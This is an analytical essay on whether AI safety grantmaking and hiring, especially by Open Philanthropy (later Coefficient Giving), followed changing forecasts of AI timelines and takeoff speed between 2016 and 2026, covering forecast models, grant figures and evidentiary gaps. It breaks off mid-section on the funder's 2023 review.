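# Did AI safety funding and hiring follow changing expectations about AI takeoff?

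## What would it mean for funding and hiring to track takeoff expectations?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, either through misuse or because its makers lose control of it. Charitable donors have paid for much of this work since the mid-2010s, and the large AI companies run their own safety teams. People in the field have argued for years about when AI will transform the world and how abruptly, and since 2020 many have come to expect this sooner. If the field acts on its forecasts, its grants and hiring should also have changed, in ways that the change in forecasts would explain.

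### Timelines and takeoff speed

The forecasts concern transformative AI, a term from the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by the funder's chief executive, Berger, and its president, Oehlsen, defines transformative AI as AI that drives changes at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution. "Timelines" are expectations about when it will arrive. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036.

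*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes takeoff as a feedback loop in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. An early coding assistant might do 1% of that work, and later systems 5% or 50%. Eventually, millions of copies of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do anything a person can, do all of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, define takeoff speed as the time between AI of roughly human ability and AI that far exceeds people in almost every area. This takes days, weeks or months in a fast takeoff and years or decades in a slow one.

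Imagine two forecasters, Ines and Tom, who both expect transformative AI at the end of 2032, meaning a system that can do any research job a person does at a computer. Ines thinks the system will immediately start improving its own software and will leave human researchers far behind by the spring of 2033. Tom thinks slow experiments, chip factories and power supply will hold it back until about 2045. They have the same timeline, but Ines expects a takeoff of four months and Tom expects one of twelve years. Suppose each has $10 million to spend on AI safety. Ines has to get everything ready by the end of 2032, while Tom can reasonably spend part of the money on students who will be in mid-career when the hardest problems come up.

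Writers use "slow takeoff" in different senses. The researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff by economic growth. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense is fast, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while one growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Other writers use "slow" for a takeoff without sudden jumps, however long it lasts. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to this usage, which its author long took to refer to calendar time, and argues that a smooth takeoff might well be the quicker kind. Calendar time is the sense that matters to a funder, who needs to know how many months there will be to act.

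Someone can combine any expectation about when AGI will arrive with any expectation about how fast takeoff will be. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, for instance, lays out the case, which it links to OpenAI, for wanting AGI soon and a gradual takeoff after it. In practice, though, shorter timelines tend to go with faster takeoff, and the research organization Forethought gives two reasons in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). First, AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. The software loop runs fastest and AI will probably automate it first, so an early takeoff is more likely to be a software intelligence explosion, which needs little new hardware. Second, if each improvement is hard to get, transformative AI arrives later and progress after it is slower. A forecaster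 who moves the date from 2045 to 2028 has therefore probably moved toward a faster takeoff too, perhaps without saying so.

### Who pays and who does the work

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of the field's funders, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total for all the funders it lists. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.

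### What the forecasts are supposed to favour

The simplest implication of short timelines is that funders should spend soon, since money held back for 2040 can't affect a system that arrives in 2028. Short timelines also affect where safety work should happen. Forethought reasons that if AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have done it, in a world without binding treaties on AI or major US government spending on safety. That makes plans that rely on existing techniques more valuable, along with lab-internal work, meaning safety work by a company's own employees or by outsiders with employee-like access. Many safety researchers already work in or with the leading companies, and those companies are more likely to use their methods than a later Chinese or government project would be.

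A fast takeoff is also a reason to build rapid-response capacity, meaning money, staff and procedures that can be used within days or weeks. An organization that takes a year to hire would not have new staff in place before a four-month takeoff ended.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that even people who hope for a slow takeoff should mostly assume a fast one when doing direct safety research. A slow takeoff would alarm the public, and the alarm might bring in hundreds of times as much safety work as everyone had done before, so early work would be a small part of the total. As a hypothetical example, suppose the field does 1,000 researcher-years of work before takeoff. If takeoff is fast and nothing more gets done, one extra year adds 0.1% to the total. If takeoff is slow and brings another 100,000 researcher-years, the same extra year adds about 0.001%. This argument makes it harder to infer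 funders' beliefs from their budgets, because a funder who accepts it could come to think a slow takeoff is twice as likely as before and consistently leave the research budget unchanged.

Long timelines and slow takeoffs favour work that takes years to produce results. Forethought's examples include outreach to school and university students, support for politicians in junior offices who may later hold senior ones, and an AI safety community in China. Academic research fits the same pattern. So does governance work (research, policy and advocacy on how governments, companies and international bodies should manage AI), because a slow takeoff gives institutions warning and time to respond. Open Philanthropy's early grants went largely to academic research, new institutions and training, at a time when it thought transformative AI was probably decades off. These grants seem to fit the pattern,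 but Berger and Oehlsen write that Open Philanthropy chose them because the field was so young that nobody knew which interventions would help.

Two of these predictions are in serious dispute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, argues that a fast takeoff is a reason to do more governance work now. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians and chief executives serve terms of several years, and superintelligent AI would not necessarily shorten either by much. The rules and people already in place when a fast takeoff begins would therefore govern it. Some bargains are also possible only beforehand. While neither the United States nor China knows who will win, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of all of them. Afterwards, the winner has no reason to share. If so, a rise in governance grants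 cannot by itself show which takeoff a funder expects. The kind of governance work is better evidence, since laws and treaties meant to be in force before takeoff suggest a fast one, while agencies that can learn as they go suggest a slow one.

Forethought also challenges the advice to spend soon. Two of its researchers separately estimated how good the future would be, provided AI does not take over, if AI research became fully automatic in 2027, 2035 or 2045. One rated the 2035 case about 1.3 times as good as the 2027 case, and the other about 1.5 times. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more in the 2035 case, so work focused on 2027 would have to reduce the risk by 30 to 50% more to do as much good in expectation. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly achieve this because they can start at once. It doubts that funders can, because on a 2027 timeline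 the field would run short of skilled people before it ran short of money, and good uses for tens of billions of dollars would be hard to find. The researchers say their ranking could easily have been different on another day, so the ratios deserve little trust. But the argument about the shortage of skilled people does not depend on the ratios, and it can give even a funder with fairly short timelines good reasons to hold some money back.

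### Four tests

Funding and hiring track takeoff expectations if they change after expectations do and in the direction the new expectations imply, if funders and employers cite those expectations as their reason, and if other causes do not explain the change as well.

For funding and hiring to track takeoff expectations, expectations have to change first and allocation afterwards, with a lag, possibly a long one, that the pace of hiring and grantmaking can explain. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) noted that timelines seemed to have shortened but left open whether Open Philanthropy should advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster.

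Direction means how spending is divided among kinds of work. If a funder gives $60 million to technical research and $40 million to governance, doubling both leaves the shares unchanged. The larger total could reflect the advice to spend early, but it could equally reflect an increase in the donor's wealth. A shift in shares toward the kind of work that the new forecast favours is much harder to explain by wealth.

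An organization meets the test of stated reason if it cited changed expectations about takeoff speed when it changed its funding or hiring. A funder who says only that AI is coming sooner does not meet the test, because that is a claim about timelines.

Rival causes are the hardest to deal with. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from the second half of 2026, gives two reasons for a steep rise in AI grants. The first is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The second is that a wave of new donors may be coming, and organizations need time to grow before they can use the money well. The second reason is unrelated to how near the danger is. In the same year, Coefficient Giving was also expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, which AI forecasts don't obviously explain. The post therefore passes the test of stated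 reason for timelines, but it doesn't mention takeoff speed, and it supplies a rival cause.

Factors other than takeoff expectations can also change spending. Berger blamed slow growth in technical safety grants on the difficulty of hiring senior staff and on disappointing results from earlier grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) attributes the later expansion partly to more capable AI making safety experiments more tractable. Public attention can raise or lower spending.

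These causes are also hard to separate from changes in the forecasts. A striking new model can shorten people's timelines, raise the value of the AI shares that some donors own, and give researchers better systems to experiment on, all in the same month. If grants rose the following year, the timing would fit all three explanations. Changes in the mix of funding and hiring, and the reasons organizations gave before the money arrived, do more to distinguish them.

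### The evidence

The records are grant databases, annual reviews, headcounts and strategy statements, all of which have gaps that could hide a trend or create a false one.

It is hard to infer funders' motives from grant databases. *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* introduces a database that lists the fund, project, grantee and amount for grants from EA Funds, a group of charitable funds in the effective altruism movement. Fund managers used to publish their reasoning too, but found the reports time-consuming to write.

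Open Philanthropy's database also generally leaves out money that the organization advises for donors other than Good Ventures, a problem that has grown since 2024. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds in 2024, and over $200 million of more than $1 billion in 2025. Berger called the resulting picture "increasingly inaccurate". Both figures cover every cause the organization supports, and the share within AI safety could be quite different. If an outside donor took over a grant that Good Ventures used to pay for, the database would show a cut even though the grant continued.

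Totals also depend on what a funder counts. A commitment is money promised in a given year, which the grantee may receive over several. Coefficient Giving's $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, covers three years, or roughly $23 million a year. Total commitments can therefore rise sharply one year and fall the next while grantees' budgets barely change. The total also depends on which categories are included. For 2024, Coefficient Giving has published figures of $46 million for technical safety and $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together. Its giving in 2025 was 3.4 times as high as in 2024 on the narrow definition and 2.1 times as high on the wide one.

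The figures for the smaller funders are rougher. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* relies on best guesses from public information, counts some money twice when one funder gives through another, and has no total for Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants. Its figure for the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, is uncertain because the fund has not published a payout report in a long time.

Headcounts are even weaker evidence. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated each organization's current safety staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then applied that number to every year since the organization's founding. It therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety staff in both 2010 and 2025. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 put it at no more than 30 people in total, compared with the estimate of about 50, and the compiler agreed that the estimate was too high. Under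 this method, the total can rise only when someone founds a new organization. If every existing employer had doubled its safety staff after a startling forecast, the estimates would be higher for all past years and wouldn't show when the hiring happened. The count probably also misses people inside AI companies, because it includes full-time safety teams but not staff who do safety work some of the time. This makes it especially weak evidence on whether work moved into the companies.

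Strategy statements and annual reviews give reasons for decisions, but organizations write them for an audience. Coefficient Giving's post on urgent scaling also launches a programme for founders and invites job applications, and a sense of urgency helps with both. Admissions that embarrass the writer deserve more weight, such as Berger's concession that technical safety spending in 2024 had been too slow. Statements also say far more about dates than about takeoff speed. Berger and Oehlsen list takeoff speeds among the subjects worth forecasting and mention early modelling in which automated software engineering sets off a feedback loop in AI progress, but they do not connect either to a decision to move money.

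## How did takeoff expectations change between 2020 and 2026?

Open Philanthropy had an AI forecast before it had much of an AI budget. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He was fairly confident of that figure, but highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He relied mainly on long conversations with three early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, because he thought most people who answered expert surveys had replied off the cuff. He also wrote that without this belief AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. Open Philanthropy's staff did not publish a comparable model of takeoff speed until 2023.

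### Earlier dates, 2020 to 2023

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed forecast, known as the biological anchors report. Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. The estimates ranged from about 10^24 operations, the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10^41, the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between the two, based on training neural networks about as powerful as a brain. Cotra then estimated when a company or government could afford such a training run, which would happen sooner with better algorithms, cheaper computing or larger budgets. The report put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%, with a median date around 2050.

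In 2021, Karnofsky drew on this and other staff reports for a post on his blog, Cold Takes. *Where AI forecasting stands today* gives more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The figure for 2036 had hardly changed since the first estimate five years earlier.

In August 2022, Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised the probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Part of the reason was that AI systems had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters had predicted, but Cotra's first listed reason was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 Cotra had imagined a system that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, especially scientific research. By 2022 Cotra thought automating most of the work of AI researchers would be enough, since AI would then improve quickly enough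 to automate the other sciences soon afterwards. For example, if building an AI scientist would take ten more years of work, AI developers that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

This argument about takeoff speed shortened a timeline. Cotra expected the automation of AI research to be fairly rapid but continuous, and gave no figure for how long it would take. One reader objected that AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for computers to run experiments, so automating the researchers would speed up research less than Cotra supposed. People were still arguing about this in 2026.

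Cotra's probabilities were rough. Another reader pointed out that 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050 imply almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then only 1 a year over the next decade. Cotra defended the general shape, arguing that companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on computing for decades, but conceded that more reflection would shift the numbers.

AI researchers outside the safety field also brought their dates forward. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Between the two surveys, the aggregate date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the 2050s date in Cotra's original forecast is no longer plausible, although most of the premises held up. According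 to the post, the dates now under discussion range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### Gradual or sudden takeoff

The best-known argument about takeoff speed had little to do with these dates, though it took place while they were changing. In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, published long written conversations between its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano, who defines slow takeoff in terms of economic growth. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, someone will build and sell a slightly worse one that can transform it slightly less. He therefore expected growth to speed up visibly over several years.

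Yudkowsky doubted that weaker AI systems would matter much. Human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, yet people went to the moon, so he argued that a small improvement in design can bring a very large jump in ability. He also expected regulation and institutional inertia to keep half-capable systems out of most of the economy, so growth figures might look ordinary until shortly before AI could take over. The crux is whether weaker systems find enough buyers, and enough uses in AI research, to make the increase in ability gradual.

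Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by about two to one, and a mathematics contest is only distantly related to the economy-wide question they were arguing about.

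In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can automate all of them.

The model starts from effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and that training one able to do the first 20% would take about 10,000 times fewer. Takeoff lasts as long as companies take to increase effective compute by that factor, which they can do by spending more on each training run, using better chips and improving their algorithms. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, takeoff would last four years.

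The increase would speed up over time, though, because by the start of takeoff AI can already do a fifth of cognitive work, including some of the work of chip designers and AI researchers, and it does more each year. In a hypothetical case where effective compute grows tenfold in the first year, thirtyfold in the second and at a rate of a hundredfold a year after that, companies cross the gap in about two years and nine months. The work AI still cannot do slows them down, because in Davidson's equations a large supply of AI labour only partly makes up for a shortage of people on those tasks.

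Davidson varied the assumptions and arrived at a median of about three years, with a 10% chance of less than three months and a 20% chance of more than ten years. Going from the end of that period to superintelligence would probably take less than another year. Three years is short for a funder that supports doctoral students. But the range is wide enough to justify almost any portfolio, and it is hard to tell when AI became able to do 20% of cognitive work, which is the starting point.

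### Faster takeoff in 2025, but later dates by the summer

Davidson's model includes chips as well as software. After Davidson moved to Forethought, the organization turned to software alone in 2025. In March of that year, Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether AI could keep speeding up its own improvement on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion.

Whether automating AI research would cause an explosion in software progress depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months,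 the second takes a little over four and the third takes three, and the endless series of doublings would fit into less than two years if software had no limit. If r is 0.5, the doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months, so progress keeps slowing.

Eth and Davidson infer from the history of software efficiency that r is somewhat above 1, but they are very uncertain. The objection to Cotra applies more strongly here, because a fixed stock of chips also fixes the number of experiments. In August 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden nevertheless gave about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

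*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, brought the same idea to a much larger audience. In its forecast, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and makes AI research 5 times as fast. By August it is a superhuman researcher and research is 25 times as fast, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, explains that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, and Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2031.

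METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a third piece of work that spring, which gave readers a trend to extrapolate. METR timed skilled people on software tasks, then found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. These lengths, called time horizons, had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024.

In the summer, some forecasters used the same trend to argue for later dates. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, assumes that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 170 days. At that rate, going from 25-minute tasks to month-long tasks at 80% reliability would take about 8.6 doublings, or four years. Very short timelines therefore looked less likely than they had in the spring. Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July, after correcting errors in his group's model. So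 someone who followed the field through 2025 had reasons to expect a later start and a faster takeoff, the opposite of the usual pairing.

### 2026: the first measurements

Forecast dates moved earlier again in early 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would start later and last longer than in the scenario, running from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting within 2027. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using it.

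By August the group was relying mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The forecast is weakest in its estimate of current uplift, because Kokotajlo's inputs ranged from 1.04 to 1.2 in METR's estimates to an average of 4 in a survey of Anthropic employees.

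In August, their timelines got slightly shorter, but their modelled takeoff got slower. They had previously ignored the time needed to train a new model before a better algorithm is of any use, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland then adjusted the result back toward a faster takeoff because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing. They also wrote that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seemed "increasingly fraught", which is a problem for both their framework and Davidson's.

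In autumn 2026, companies began to publish figures on how much AI was already speeding up AI research. These figures bear directly on takeoff speed, whereas time horizons are mainly useful for estimating when AI will reach some level. Anthropic reported in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents had completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. If the hardest tasks limit the pace of research, the lowest success rate matters more than the average.

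METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic moved forecasters most. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one adds models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence behind the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

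Later that month OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each one predicts text it has not seen. Cotra (by then at METR), Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

Sceptics had ordinary explanations for both results. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in a running comment thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was late to the same method, which would make this a one-time gain that would not compound. METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI assistance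 probably mattered more in late 2025.

This cannot explain the fall in pretraining loss, because companies do pretraining before any reinforcement learning. Another LessWrong user, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*), suggests that the loss fell because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the fall in loss should slow when the backlog runs out, and loss figures for models trained in 2027 would help test this explanation. Until then, the sceptics need a separate explanation for each company, which is possible but makes their case somewhat weaker than if either explanation were enough alone.

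*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's assessment, calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of a figure that high by November had been below 4%. Progress had reached this speed five months earlier than in the group's scenario *AI 2027*. The group now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had given that a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, so they thought it quite possible that this would follow within a year of the Superhuman AI Researcher.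 All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

They wrote quickly and warned of possible errors. Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The result also surprised close followers of the subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz, a commentator who already thought takeoff was close, changed his expectations only slightly.

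### Forecasters who still expect decades

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record on short-range forecasts) answered 2047.

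The panel's medians are later than 2027 partly because the question asked about "every occupation", a much higher bar than AI research. AI could transform the world while a few professions were still not automated. The panel also answered six months before METR's assessment. But the medians assume that the milestone arrives this century, and they would be even later if they allowed for it arriving after 2100 or never.

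The panel's dates are somewhat less reliable given forecasters' track record. In a March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger noted that new models had reached benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or domain experts predicted, though the domain experts had lately been more accurate. This shows that both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress over the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about whether AI will soon be able to do work that nobody can score.

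That disagreement is the main reason the two camps have not converged. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to research is like designing a good test, takeoff could stall while coding keeps improving. But *AI 2027* forecasts that judgment will improve along its own fast trend, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

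### The two columns side by side

The table gives each forecast in its author's own terms. A dash means the forecast covered only the other column. The takeoff figures are not directly comparable because Davidson measures from 20% automation and the AI Futures Project measures from full automation of coding.

| Date | Forecaster | Timelines | Takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036 | – |
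| 2020 | Cotra | 15% by 2036; median about 2050 | – |
| 2021 | Christiano and Yudkowsky | – | Years of visible acceleration against a sudden jump |
| 2022 | Cotra | 35% by 2036; median about 2040 | Fairly rapid and continuous, no figure |
| 2023 | Davidson | – | Median about 3 years |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder in 2027 | Under a year |
| July 2025 | Lifland | Median moves from 2031 to 2033 | – |
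| August 2025 | Davidson and Houlden | – | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under 1 |
| April 2026 | AI Futures Project | Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | – |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Medians of 2047 and 2050 for a broader milestone | – |
| August 2026 | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Slightly earlier | Somewhat slower |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | 35–65% chance of full white-collar automation before 2028 |

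Between 2020 and 2022, expectations changed mainly about timelines, and among AI researchers at large this continued through 2023. With Davidson's model in 2023, the funder's staff had their first figure for takeoff speed. Arguments for a fast takeoff grew stronger throughout 2025, while forecast dates moved earlier in the spring and later in the summer. In the first months of 2026, dates moved much more than expected speed. November 2026 was the only time new evidence clearly shifted forecasts toward both sooner and faster, and it did so for only some forecasters. A grant approved before then cannot have been a response to that evidence.

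### What the grantmakers believed

Open Philanthropy's own expectations are harder to establish. In its collection of staff writing, it states that it has no institutional view on these questions and that its staff often disagree. Cotra's median and Davidson's three years were therefore never its official forecasts, and a programme officer could approve grants without accepting either. The nearest thing to a common position is what its leaders have written under their own names.

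In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the 10% estimate from 2016 had felt "very bold at the time", but that some of the funder's early views now seemed accurate or even conservative. They gave no date of their own but cited users of the forecasting site Metaculus, whose median date for AGI was then June 2033.

Berger was more candid in a March 2026 letter, which said that people with short AGI timelines had been much more accurate than Berger, "especially the last couple of months". Berger had started each of the previous few years accepting in principle that AI progress might not slow down, while half-expecting that it would. After several such years, continued fast progress looked like the default. Berger also cautioned that timelines sometimes seem to get longer in the summer and shorter in the winter, and that extrapolating from recent gains drives financial bubbles. The admission is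 credible because it reflects poorly on Berger's forecasts, and it suggests that in 2024 and 2025 the head of the largest funder expected slower progress than the funder's own researchers had been describing.

Others at the organization changed their minds at about the same time. *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026) explained to his family and friends why AI could transform the world in the coming years. Rosenfeld, the deputy director for global catastrophic risks, had worked on AI risk for a couple of years but had only begun to feel in the previous few months that transformative AI was likely and might come very soon.

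These statements are about dates and the pace of ordinary progress. Someone could agree with all of them and still expect takeoff to last three months or ten years. Davidson and Cotra, who had studied the length of takeoff in most detail, had both left the funder in 2025.

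## How did the largest funder's AI safety spending change, and why?

Open Philanthropy's AI grants were growing slowly and unevenly when Cotra published the biological anchors forecast in 2020. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, an outside analysis from July 2022, fitted a straight line to the annual totals in the public grant database. The line rose by about $9 million a year but explained only 40% of the variation between years. Extending it to 2025 gave a projection of $105 million. In 2025, the funder's technical safety grants alone reached $157 million, and its wider AI total was more than three times the projection.

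Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending from 2020 to 2023 is hard to reconstruct, because its annual reviews for 2022 and 2023 give totals for all causes combined but no figure for AI. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* adds up the AI safety grants in the database to get about $46 million for 2023, $63.6 million for 2024 and $336 million in total since 2017. The median grant was about $257,000 and the average was $1.67 million, so a few large grants can change a year's total substantially.

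Open Philanthropy's own figure for 2024 is $168 million, well over twice the outside count, probably mainly because it files much of its AI training and outreach under a separate heading for catastrophic risks in general. Joining the two series would therefore be a mistake. The outside count for all AI safety in 2023 and Open Philanthropy's figure for technical safety in 2024 are both $46 million, but they cover different categories, so the match doesn't show that spending was flat.

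### Rapid growth, then a pause

Open Philanthropy's AI grants belong to its portfolio for global catastrophic risks, which also covers biosecurity and training for people who want to work in either field. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, reported that grants from this portfolio grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. Published forecasts hardly changed for most of that time.

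Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, wrote that the number and size of good opportunities had long limited this spending, and that the fields had now matured enough to absorb more. He did not mention forecasts. It is unclear how much of the growth was in AI. Spending in the database's AI category rose by $9 million a year, much too slowly to account for the growth, so biosecurity and general community building probably made up a large part of it.

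In early 2022, Open Philanthropy planned to double its 2021 giving of about $400 million that year and to triple it, to about $1.2 billion, by 2025. Its total giving in 2025 was a little over $1 billion, so it had planned most of its overall growth before ChatGPT was released and before Cotra revised her forecast dates. Changes in the share that went to AI are therefore more informative than growth in the total.

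The plan ran into trouble within months. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price collapsed and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, still owned a lot of the stock. The funder had tentatively set aside $500 million for the charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator of global health programmes, but gave them $350 million. It also paused new funding commitments for work on catastrophic risks until early 2023.

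In August 2022, during the crash, Cotra, the funder's own analyst, moved the forecast for transformative AI sharply earlier. If the funder had been acting on that forecast, new commitments should have sped up over the following months, but they stopped. The pause can fairly be described as a brief interruption while the donors worked out how much money they had left, but it still means that their wealth determined the funder's commitments when it conflicted with the forecast.

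### 2023: a higher bar and more staff

At the end of 2022 Open Philanthropy began an internal review of how to divide its money between global health and catastrophic risks. In a 2024 account, Berger gave three considerations that favoured catastrophic risks, and only a small part of one concerns expectations about AI.

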